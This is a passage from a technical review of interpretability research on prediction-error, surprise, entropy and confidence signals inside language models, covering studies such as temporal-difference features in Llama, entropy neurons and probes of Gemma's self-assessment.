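| Compared with entropy | No | No | No |
| Compared with correctness | No | No | No |

None of these residuals can establish that the model itself performs subtraction, because the researcher does the subtraction when computing them. They also can't establish downward dependence or precision weighting unless an intervention shows that the model uses a matching signal. Omission responses can't be tested cleanly with text.

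Trajectory extrapolation error correlates only weakly with surprise, which is evidence against treating it as the model's own prediction error. The other two residuals have not been compared with surprise, so they may track it better or worse.

### Controls for a poor predictor

The most basic control is to test the predictor on new text and report whether it beats simple guesses, such as the average activation or the previous one, and by how much. If it doesn't, the residual mostly measures how poor the predictor is. Researchers could then improve the predictor in steps. If the residual reflects unexpected content, its relationship with surprise should become clearer as the predictor improves, as in the example with *bread* and *cakes*.

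Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used features from earlier tokens to reduce the error that a standard sparse autoencoder leaves at the current token. Features from the previous token removed 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of that error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The gain is tiny partly because the autoencoder already receives the current activation as input. It disappeared when the researchers took the earlier features from a mixture of unrelated sentences instead, which shows that it depends on the actual context.

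Luo and colleagues also built an autoencoder in which each feature fades at its own learned rate. This adds one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in all, while the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion. With the same training budget, the simpler method reconstructed activations more accurately, so a larger predictor doesn't guarantee a cleaner residual.

Researchers need a separate control for word identity. They could subtract each word's average activation before fitting the predictor, or use the same words in expected and unexpected positions. Comparing the results with those from an untrained copy of the model would also help, as it did with PredNet.

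Even the best possible predictor would leave larger residuals in uncertain contexts, because activations vary more with the next word in those contexts. A correlation with entropy alone would therefore prove little. G. and Lindsey used entropy, surprise and the difference between the two as separate targets when they probed activations directly. Researchers could calculate all three from the same model run they use to compute residuals.

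## Interventions on error signals inside language models

Intervening on an error signal can show whether a model uses it, which researchers can't learn just by computing a residual. Researchers have intervened on signals for reward prediction error in simple games and for surprise at the latest token.

### Reward prediction errors in Llama

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will eventually earn by taking action a in state s. After each step the agent knows more, and the temporal-difference error measures how far the new information departs from the old estimate:

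δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent then adds a fraction α of the error to its old estimate.

Suppose an agent expects 5 points from going left. Going left earns nothing immediately but leads to a place where the best action is worth 8 points. If γ is 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 5 = 2.92. With an α of 0.1, the estimate for going left rises from 5 to 5.292. If the best action there had been worth only 2 points, the error would have been −3.02 and the estimate would have fallen.

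This error can be positive or negative, whereas surprise is never negative. An unexpected win and an unexpected loss can be equally surprising as text, but the win produces a positive error and the loss a negative one. Neuroscientists have linked similar errors to dopamine neurons in several species.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the first evidence of temporal difference errors inside a large language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a game described in text. In each round, Llama chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run. Llama often found the best sequence of choices, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A Q-learning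 agent, which uses temporal difference errors to update its estimates, predicted Llama's choices better than an agent that considered only the immediate reward.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers, using activations from the word just before each choice. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning agent's error, which is about a third of the variation. The feature's activation also jumped when they changed the rewards or the routes partway through a run. Because they always recorded at the same word, differences between words can't explain the correlation, though they might in the Phi-2 study.

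The researchers then set this feature to zero before each choice. Llama scored significantly lower, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learning agent. Setting the feature in block 34 with the lowest correlation to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the error feature by −10 instead, features in later blocks correlated less with both the agent's errors and its value estimates.

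They tested two more tasks in a similar way.

| Task | What Llama did | Features switched off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Chose actions to earn points | One, in block 34 | Lower scores |
| 5 × 5 grid | Predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent | Four, from block 40 onwards | Worse predictions |
| Walk on a graph | Predicted the next of 15 nodes, with no rewards | One, in block 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent |

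In the grid, each of the four features had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's error, and switching off control features made very little difference. In the graph, accuracy could not exceed 25 per cent because every node had four equally likely neighbours. The error there concerned how often the walk would later visit each node, rather than how many points it would earn. Llama's features had a correlation of up to 0.60 with this error, but only 0.18 with surprise about the next node.

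That comparison is weak evidence against a surprise signal. Once the graph is familiar, every permitted step has a probability of one quarter and a surprise of 2 bits, so a signal that tracked overall surprise would hardly vary.

The interventions also have limits. Removing a single feature could damage more than an error signal, because only a few dozen of each autoencoder's features varied during a task and each may carry a lot of information about the game. The control features, chosen for their low correlation with the error, may have mattered less to the task in general. For the game, the researchers averaged the error over the last four steps, partly because that setting fitted Llama's activations well. In the graph task, the correlation with the error recovered within a few blocks of the lesion, although the representation of the graph remained disrupted. Llama may have had a second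 copy of the signal or recalculated it from the context.

A reviewer suggested that Llama might just copy what it had done in the same state during the most successful round. In the final version of the paper, Demircan and colleagues (2025) reported that Q-learning predicted Llama's choices in the game better than copying did. The two explanations made similar predictions in the small grid, so the researchers tried a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each round. Copying performed at about chance level there, but Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves.

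The researchers also repeated most of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both models had features that correlated with the errors, although neither played the two-step game as well as Llama. The researchers did not report switching these features off, so the evidence that such features affect behaviour comes only from Llama.

The researchers calculated the errors from a separate Q-learning agent and did not compare the features with Llama's own surprise or entropy, so these results do not show that the signal tracks Llama's uncertainty.

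### Errors about the chance of success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a prediction error that depends on how often the model is right. At the end of each paragraph of a worked mathematics answer, they had the model complete the answer several times and counted how many completions were correct. If 2 in 10 were correct before a paragraph and 7 in 10 after it, the paragraph's prediction error was about +0.5. A logical mistake would produce a negative prediction error.

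They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict these errors from the activations of two Qwen-2.5 models that had received reinforcement learning. The probe worked about as well when they kept only a small fraction of its inputs. They call those inputs dopamine neurons, although each is one coordinate of the residual stream. In their examples, one of these coordinates, in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

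This is closer to tracking uncertainty than the Llama result, because the target is a change in the model's own chance of being right. But Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. If gains and losses were equally common, a probe that told them apart but didn't measure their size could still reach a rank correlation of about 0.87. The researchers also rescaled each coordinate using its average over the whole response, so the value at a given paragraph depended partly on text the model wrote later.

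The interventions were on a different set of coordinates, called value neurons, which predict whether the answer will be right. Setting the top 1 per cent of these to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. In one of these layers, zeroing value neurons changed accuracy on factual questions by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen coordinates may have unusually large activations, which many computations could depend on.

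They also set the top 20 per cent of value neurons to zero and recorded the dopamine neuron in layer 5. Its peaks and dips shifted, whereas removing random coordinates had little effect. This would be expected if the error depends on an earlier prediction of success. But removing just 1 per cent of the value neurons in one layer had badly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, so the larger lesion may have affected the dopamine neuron by disrupting most of the model's processing.

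Nobody switched off the dopamine neurons, but the researchers used their probe to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph. This raised average accuracy on three models to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for random choice. The signal therefore contains useful information, but here the search procedure used it, and the model itself may not use it.

### A representation of surprise

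G. and Lindsey studied surprise about tokens directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. They compared the base model, trained only to predict text, with the instruct model, which had further training to act as an assistant. To find a representation of surprise, they took four steps:

1. They ran the model over text and recorded the activations at every token. Their main analysis used layer 21 of 80.
2. They calculated each token's surprise from the model's prediction at the previous position.
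3. They sorted the tokens by surprise and divided them into bins, using 20 or 40 in the detailed analysis.
4. They averaged the activations in each bin. This average is the bin's centroid.

The centroids formed a curve ordered from expected tokens to surprising ones. The researchers found similar curves for the entropy of the prediction before the token, the entropy of the next prediction, surprise minus entropy, and several other quantities.

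An orderly curve of averages is easier to obtain than an accurate reading for each token, because averaging removes the variation within a bin. The researchers did not report how precisely one could recover a single token's surprise, nor did they match the bins for word frequency or identity. If the low-surprise bins contain many commas and word endings, part of the curve may reflect the kinds of token in each bin rather than surprise.

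The directions of these curves depended on whose text the model was reading. For most quantities, the directions were much the same in the instruct model reading web text as in the base model. When the instruct model read its own replies, they were very different. In the main comparison, the cosine between matching centroids averaged near zero across all layers. In a more detailed comparison at layer 21, it ranged from −0.06 to −0.38.

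To test whether the chat format caused the difference, the researchers kept the format and the instruct model fixed and replaced only the assistant's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The directions for the instruct model's own text and for the Qwen text were still nearly perpendicular. A surprise probe trained on web text may therefore fail on text that the model writes itself, which is where a user would most want to know how uncertain the model is.

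It is less clear how much of the curves' shape stays the same. One set of figures in the paper gives a similarity of 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale that ignores rotation, while another gives at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities. If the second set is right, the model mostly keeps the arrangement of the centroids but rotates it into new directions.

### Steering with surprise and with entropy

To test whether the model uses these representations, G. and Lindsey steered it towards individual centroids. If c is the centroid of the chosen bin, m is the average of the centroids and f sets the strength, the change is

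new h = h + f (c − m)

They made this change in many layers during the same run and measured the entropy of the next-token distribution.

| | Entropy directions | Surprise directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Strength f | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Text used to find the directions | The model's own replies | Own replies, and web text for the base model |
| Effect on output entropy | 0.04 nats in chat, 0.06 on web text | Roughly as large as the change in surprise |

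The entropy bins covered a range of 0.93 nats. If the direction controlled output entropy, steering towards a bin 0.5 nats higher should have raised it by about 0.5 nats. The measured effect was about 1 per cent of that in chat and 3.5 per cent on web text. Steering towards high surprise, by contrast, clearly raised the entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it.

One can read the entropy of the next prediction from the activations, but changing how they represent that entropy barely changes the prediction. The entropy direction could be a by-product of whatever makes the model uncertain. The surprise direction appears to be one of the causes of uncertainty, since the model becomes less certain about the next token when its activations indicate that the last one was unexpected.

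The two results are harder to compare than they look because the tests used different layers and strengths. The entropy test stopped at layer 20, leaving about 60 layers for the model to recalculate its uncertainty. It also used only the directions from the model's own replies, which are nearly perpendicular to those for other text, so their weak effect on web text is not surprising. Steering with the surprise and entropy directions in the same layers and at the same strength would show whether surprise has the larger effect.

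The positive result for surprise is harder to dismiss. A large arbitrary change to the activations might confuse the model and raise its entropy, but a change in the opposite direction would be unlikely to lower it. The words stayed the same, so the effect can't come from replacing a common word with a rare one. The experiment lacks a control that takes equally long steps along other directions, such as one that separates common words from rare ones.

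### Surprise relative to entropy

Before steering the activations, G. and Lindsey had changed the words. They gave the model a context, recorded the entropy H of its prediction, and added one token, which had a surprise S. They then recorded the entropy H′ of the following prediction. For each context they tried 20 tokens, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

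(H′ − H)/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β

The slope a measures how strongly excess surprise affects the next prediction. The constant β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The slope was similar for the instruct model at the start of a chat reply and for both the instruct and base models on web text. The constant was near zero for web text and strongly negative in chat.

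For an illustration, take a starting entropy of 2 bits and invented values of 0.2 for a and −0.5 for β in chat.

| Surprise of the added token | Relative excess | Next entropy, web text | Next entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | −0.5 | 1.8 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 2 bits | 0 | 2.0 bits | 1.0 bit |
| 5 bits | 1.5 | 2.6 bits | 1.6 bits |

On web text, a token changes the model's entropy only if it is either more surprising or less surprising than expected. In chat, the entropy drops even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected, so the difference between actual and expected surprise can't alone explain why the instruct model is so certain when it replies.

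In this relationship, the same surprise has less effect when the model was already uncertain, which is similar to the pattern that precision weighting in predictive coding should produce. But both sides of the equation divide by the starting entropy H, so both ratios can become very large when H is small. Combining contexts with different values of H could therefore create part of the straight line even if surprise had no effect. Fitting a separate line to each context would be a better test, because H is constant within a context.

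The added words are also a confound, since a less likely word may be harder to continue for reasons other than surprise. The steering experiment avoids this problem. Together, the two experiments make it likely that surprise affects the next prediction, but they don't show that the model itself subtracts the entropy or divides by it.

The researchers also generated text from the base model at different temperatures. Lower temperatures make sampling favour likely tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 1, where average surprise matches entropy, entropy stayed about level. At lower temperatures, where average surprise was below entropy, entropy fell as the text went on. This fits the idea that a run of unsurprising tokens makes a model more certain, but low-temperature text also tends to repeat itself, which would make it easier to predict anyway.

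### Why a model is more certain about its own text

A difference in behaviour motivated these experiments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. The two kinds of text differ in many ways besides their author, so G. and Lindsey also had five instruct models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

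The result depends on the match between the model reading an answer and the model that wrote it. If one model simply wrote more predictable text, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers, and they did not. The gap is much smaller than the one between chat and web text. It was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent for models with about 2 billion.

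The base version of Llama showed no such gap. In OLMo-3 32B, which has checkpoints available from several stages of training, the gap first appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and only when the text was in the assistant's turn. It spread to other formats after the model trained on preferences between pairs of replies, and it grew further with reinforcement learning. A model can therefore develop the gap before it trains on any of its own replies.

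Even when the researchers instructed all the models to write as pirates or as scientists, each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest when that persona was the default assistant.

G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition. The surprise representation offers a partial explanation that doesn't require the model to identify the author. Text from another model contains more tokens to which the model reading it assigned low probability, and each one raises the entropy of the next prediction. On the model's own sampled text, average surprise equals entropy, so there is no excess surprise to raise the entropy. Familiarity with the style could also contribute, and the researchers leave open how much of the effect each cause explains.

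These experiments also did not score the model's answers, so they do not show whether its lower entropy on its own text means better calibration. The model may be more accurate there or merely more confident.

### Violating a planned topic

A model can be uncertain about which topic to write about, as well as about the next word. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They generated 50 replies to each request from both versions of Llama. For all eight requests, the instruct model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic came up more often.

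The researchers then interfered with the choice by writing the first few words of the reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. For the food request, the reply began *Haggis is*. These words came from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, so they were natural after that request but off-plan after the open one. For all eight topics, the instruct model's entropy over the next roughly 300 tokens was higher when the words followed the open request. In the base model the pattern was reversed, perhaps because the opening words narrowed down a choice it had not yet made.

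This looks like a prediction error about content more abstract than the next token. But the opening *Haggis is* may have been odd in form as well as in topic, since someone asked to think of a food would be more likely to begin by announcing a choice. Prefilling the model's favourite food in the same form would distinguish the two explanations. If a violated plan causes the extra entropy, *Pizza is* should raise entropy less than *Haggis is* does in a model that was going to choose pizza.

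### A separate mechanism for explicit reports

The instruct model can also report that someone else wrote the start of its reply. G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50 per cent chance of this, had it answer a question, and then asked whether it had happened. To find out what the model's verdict depended on, they changed the stored information about the user's request. For every token, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which attention at later positions reads. They replaced the keys and values for the open request with those for the specific one, without changing the visible text.

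When the model had freely chosen a different food, replacing its stored request with the request for haggis could make it wrongly report that its reply had been prefilled. This worked for all eight topics at some point in the reply. When the reply had been prefilled with *Haggis is*, the same replacement made the stored request match the reply, and the model stopped reporting the prefill. Across five topics, the probability of a *prefilled* verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

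The change worked even when the researchers made it after the reply was complete, just before the model began to assess the reply. The model must therefore compare the stored request with the reply during the assessment, rather than retrieve an error it recorded while processing the opening words.

The researchers also tested whether this comparison uses the surprise representation. They split the change that the replacement caused in attention's output into a part within the entropy and surprise directions and a part outside them. Applying only the part within those directions left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the part outside them reproduced the full effect. The model thus has at least two responses to unexpected text. A surprise signal affects how certain it is about the next token, and a later comparison affects what it reports.

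The verdicts are also a poor guide to the mechanism. In one example, the model produced a correct verdict with the explanation that its first sentence was more poetic than usual. The experiment suggests that agreement with the stored request affects the verdict, whatever explanation the model produces.

### Which signatures the experiments tested

The table compares the three error signals with the six signatures of predictive coding.

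| Signature | Reward error (Demircan and colleagues) | Change in chance of success (Xu and colleagues) | Surprise (G. and Lindsey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch scaling | Yes, at a fixed word | Only for large changes | Yes on average, but with different words |
| Omission response | Missing points should give a negative error, but no separate test | No separate test | Not tested |
| Subtraction | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
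| Downward dependence | Not tested | Removing value neurons disrupts the signal, but also the model | Not tested |
| Level separation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Precision weighting | Not tested | Not tested | Suggested by the effect of relative excess surprise |

Most of the interventions changed the error signal and measured what happened afterwards. To test for downward dependence, researchers need to change the prediction and measure the error instead. In a transformer, that means changing a prediction at an earlier position.

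Researchers could adapt the method G. and Lindsey used on explicit reports, changing the prediction at *bakes* to see whether the surprise representation at *sunlight* also changes. They would have to change only the directions that carry the next-token prediction, because replacing all the stored keys and values at *bakes* would also change the context.

A surprise direction that exists alongside the word's complete content is enough to explain all of G. and Lindsey's results. Researchers could test for subtraction by checking whether the identity of *bread* is harder to read from the upward signal after *The baker bakes* than after *The botanist measures*.

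### Layers that partly cancel each other

A different kind of subtraction does occur between layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first.

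The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Activation vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine between two random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. The pattern was also absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. The researchers interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit.

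This resembles predictive coding in that the next layer cancels part of what earlier layers wrote. But predictive coding subtracts only correctly predicted content, and there is no evidence that the features cancelled here were predictable rather than wrong guesses.

A line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.6 for *sustainability*, and tokens later in a long text had more corrections than earlier ones. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are more common when a token's meaning depends on its context. They did not compare the number of corrections with the token's surprisal or the entropy of the model's prediction before it, so these results don't show whether corrections track the model's uncertainty. The correction pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so a transformer can learn to predict text without it.

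### Error correction as protection from noise

Some recent work uses the term "error correction" to mean suppressing interference between features, which is unrelated to prediction. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature slightly activates others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves.

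Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by disturbing activations in an early layer and measuring the effect near the end of the model. Small disturbances had little effect, but beyond a certain size the effect grew quickly. They measured this threshold for two directions separately, then for mixtures of the two. If x and y are the two parts of a mixture, each divided by the threshold for its own direction, the mixtures that just reach the threshold follow

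xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

An even mixture of the two directions takes effect at the same rescaled size as either direction alone when p is 2, but has to be about 6 per cent larger when p is 2.4. In the second case, the model is more sensitive to the individual directions than to mixtures of them, as expected if it protects features and suppresses interference.

In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth, and was between 2.03 and 2.05 for three types of control direction. It was also above 2 for the concept directions in five other models. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was 3 to 3.4 for those features and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the resistance to small disturbances could have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations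 back towards the normal range.

The error here is a disturbance that the researchers introduced into the activations, not a difference between the expected token and the actual one. The experiment did not compare this disturbance with surprise or entropy. *Sunlight* after *The baker bakes* can cause a large prediction error without any noise in the activations, and noise can disturb the activations at *bread* even when the model predicted that word perfectly.

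The finding matters for steering tests of error signals because, if models resist small changes to their activations, a weak intervention can fail even when the model uses the direction. In their entropy steering, G. and Lindsey moved the activations by 1.5 times the distance from the average to each centroid, but that step could still be small compared with the whole activation. Repeating the test with several larger steps would show whether the entropy directions have no effect or take effect only above a high threshold.

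## How well internal signals predict the model's mistakes

G. and Lindsey could read the entropy of Llama's next prediction from its activations, but steering with that representation barely changed the prediction. Some individual neurons have a much clearer effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how entropy neurons, which are in the last feed-forward layer, flatten or sharpen the next-token distribution while mostly preserving the tokens' ranking.

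These neurons had puzzled earlier researchers because they add long vectors to the residual stream, yet those vectors hardly affect any token's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so it should have shrunk these neurons' weights if they had no use.

### How entropy neurons set the model's certainty

Before a transformer multiplies the residual stream by the output matrix, it normalises it, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard length. If x is the residual stream and w(v) is the output matrix's row for token v, the token's score is roughly proportional to

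w(v) · x / |x|

An entropy neuron adds a vector that is almost perpendicular to every w(v). This leaves the numerator of each score about the same but increases the denominator, so all the scores shrink by the same factor. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons' output lies almost entirely in those directions.

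Suppose *bread*, *cakes* and *sunlight* have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron then doubles the length of the residual stream.

| Next token | Original score | Surprise if it arrives | Score after doubling | Surprise if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 4 | 0.21 bits | 2 | 0.59 bits |
| cakes | 2 | 3.09 bits | 1 | 2.03 bits |
| sunlight | 0 | 5.98 bits | 0 | 3.47 bits |

*Bread* is still the most likely next word, but the entropy has risen from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. Under the flatter distribution, surprisal is 0.38 bits higher if the next word is *bread* and 2.5 bits lower if it is *sunlight*.

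Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing each neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B.

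One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, a web text misspells *mesotherapy* as *mesotheraphy*. After *Mes*, GPT-2 confidently predicts *otherapy*, and the neuron limits the loss caused by the misspelling. Because the model predicted the correct spelling, the error reflects unpredictable text rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

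Models are especially confident on repeated text because they can copy what came before. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the same neuron at its average activation from the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron's activation also dropped when they disabled the attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

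A second group of neurons moves the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token, which is a sensible guess when the context gives little help. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the prediction closer to these frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens, because the model otherwise gives them more probability than their frequency justifies.

These neurons act before the next token arrives, so they don't need to compute a prediction error. Like precision weighting, entropy neurons work by multiplication, but they scale the prediction instead of an error.

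The directions that barely affect the scores could also hold information about correctness that the output does not show. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by splitting the final residual stream into directions that strongly affect the scores and the remainder. A probe on the remainder predicted correctness well alone, but adding it to a probe on the strong directions barely improved the predictions.

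### Entropy in the middle layers

With the logit lens, researchers can also calculate entropy at every layer. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, which gives 84 entropies for a 28-layer model. It then trains a small classifier on these entropies to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across all 12 combinations of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) and four question-answering benchmarks.

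| Signal | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise of the text (perplexity) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Average entropy at the output | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Residual stream entropy at every layer, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| All three entropies at every layer, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| All three entropies at every layer, small neural network | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The first two rows compare surprise with entropy fairly, since neither score involved training. Entropy did better in eight combinations and surprise in four, including all three that used the TriviaQA benchmark. The gap between output entropy and the layer entropies is harder to interpret, because only the layer entropies were used with a classifier trained on labelled answers.

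*TriLens* also includes a mismatch signal, the difference between each layer's logit-lens distribution and the final layer's. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.89 across the four benchmarks, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the entropies. Adding it to the entropies changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001. The signal compares two predictions of the same token at different depths, so its failure to help is only weak evidence about the error between a prediction and the token that actually follows.

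A more serious limitation is that the answers seem to come from the benchmarks rather than the models. A model that reads someone else's wrong answer may become uncertain because the text is unexpected. When it writes a wrong answer itself, it has usually chosen likely tokens, so there may be much less uncertainty to detect. The wrong answers in a benchmark may also differ from the right ones in style or length, and a trained classifier can use those differences to tell them apart.

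Results on models' own answers are weaker. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the activations of the last three layers point towards the most likely token, and used this score to predict whether three models had solved mathematics and commonsense problems correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.78. The final layer gave the best predictions of the three in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. These AUROCs are not directly comparable with those from *TriLens*, because Liu and colleagues used a different signal, harder reasoning tasks and no trained classifier.

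Liu and colleagues also nudged the activations towards higher confidence as the model wrote. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 34.2 to 36.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B and from 79.9 to 81.0 per cent for Qwen-2.5-3B. Both gains are smaller than the margins of error, which are 2 to 3 points, so they are weak evidence that the signal can help a model avoid mistakes.

### A confidence signal after the answer

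A model can also assess an answer once it is complete. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The experiment had three stages:

1. Gemma answered in a few words, always choosing the most likely token, and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. A new prompt showed Gemma the question and its answer, followed by a line break, and asked whether the answer was correct.
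3. Gemma saw its verdict and answered the question again.

The researchers recorded the activations at the line break. At that point Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request to check them, so the request can't have affected the activations.

Gemma answered 75.5 per cent of the questions correctly at the first attempt and 79.2 per cent at the second. It accepted 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

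A linear probe at the line break in layer 30 predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. A baseline that combined the answer's token probabilities, Gemma's stated confidence and whether the answer was right reached 0.908. Among the 1,764 wrong answers, the probe scored 0.958 and the baseline 0.715. The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.892 for how well the probe separated the wrong answers that Gemma rejected from those it accepted, which is still well above the baseline's 0.715.

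A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer scored 0.564, so the probe isn't relying only on surface features of the text. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe scored 0.961 and the baseline 0.860.

### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

These scores measure how well the probe predicts what Gemma will say about its answer, and Gemma is often wrong about that. Suppose a probe predicted every verdict perfectly and gave only a yes or a no. A right answer would get a yes 98 per cent of the time and a wrong one 68 per cent of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for correctness would be

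0.98 × 0.32 + ½ (0.98 × 0.68 + 0.02 × 0.32) = 0.65

This is worse than Gemma's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.74 for correctness, and its token probabilities, which had 0.76.

The actual probe gives a graded score, which could predict mistakes better than a yes or a no. The score's correlation with correctness was 0.46, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width. The true value could be quite different, because the scores probably don't follow bell curves when Gemma accepts most of its answers. The probe may therefore detect mistakes slightly better than stated confidence does, but the margin is likely to be much smaller than the margin for verdicts.

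Token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better than stated confidence did, but stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 compared with 0.20.

The probe estimates the probability that Gemma will accept its own answer, and this estimate would be badly calibrated as a probability that the answer is right. Gemma accepted about 91 per cent of its answers, but only 75.5 per cent of all its answers were right. Someone who read the probe's output as confidence would overestimate Gemma's accuracy by about 15 points on average, a calibration error of at least 0.15. Researchers could fix this by training the probe on whether answers are right instead of whether Gemma accepts them.

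The activations at the line break also weakly predicted whether Gemma could correct a mistake. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which new answers were right. A probe on the activations did better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614, but would be of little practical use.

### Patching the signal

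To test whether Gemma uses the activations at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma could then no longer tell what its answer had been. They restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time and measured sensitivity, a standard score for how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

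sensitivity = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is zero if Gemma accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Sensitivity was 1.17 on the 1,000 questions in this test and fell to 0.09 when the researchers removed the answer.

| Position restored | Best layer | Sensitivity | Share of the loss recovered |
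|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |
| Token after the line break | none | no improvement | none |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the end of the prompt, where Gemma gives its verdict. A probe could also read the verdict at some positions after the line break, but restoring the activations at the two of these positions that were tested had no effect, so the information was present there without affecting Gemma's verdict.

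The activations at the line break are enough to produce most of the effect, but they aren't necessary. When the researchers replaced only those activations with an average, sensitivity hardly changed. In layer 27, replacing the activations at the last token of the answer reduced sensitivity to 0.82, and replacing them at both positions reduced it to 0.31. Gemma therefore seems to hold the relevant information at both positions.

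These experiments restored the whole activation vector at the line break, which may contain the answer as well as an estimate of whether it is correct. If it does, later layers could compute that estimate from the answer. Restoring only the direction that the probe found would better test whether the estimate is already present at the line break.

### Is the signal a prediction error?

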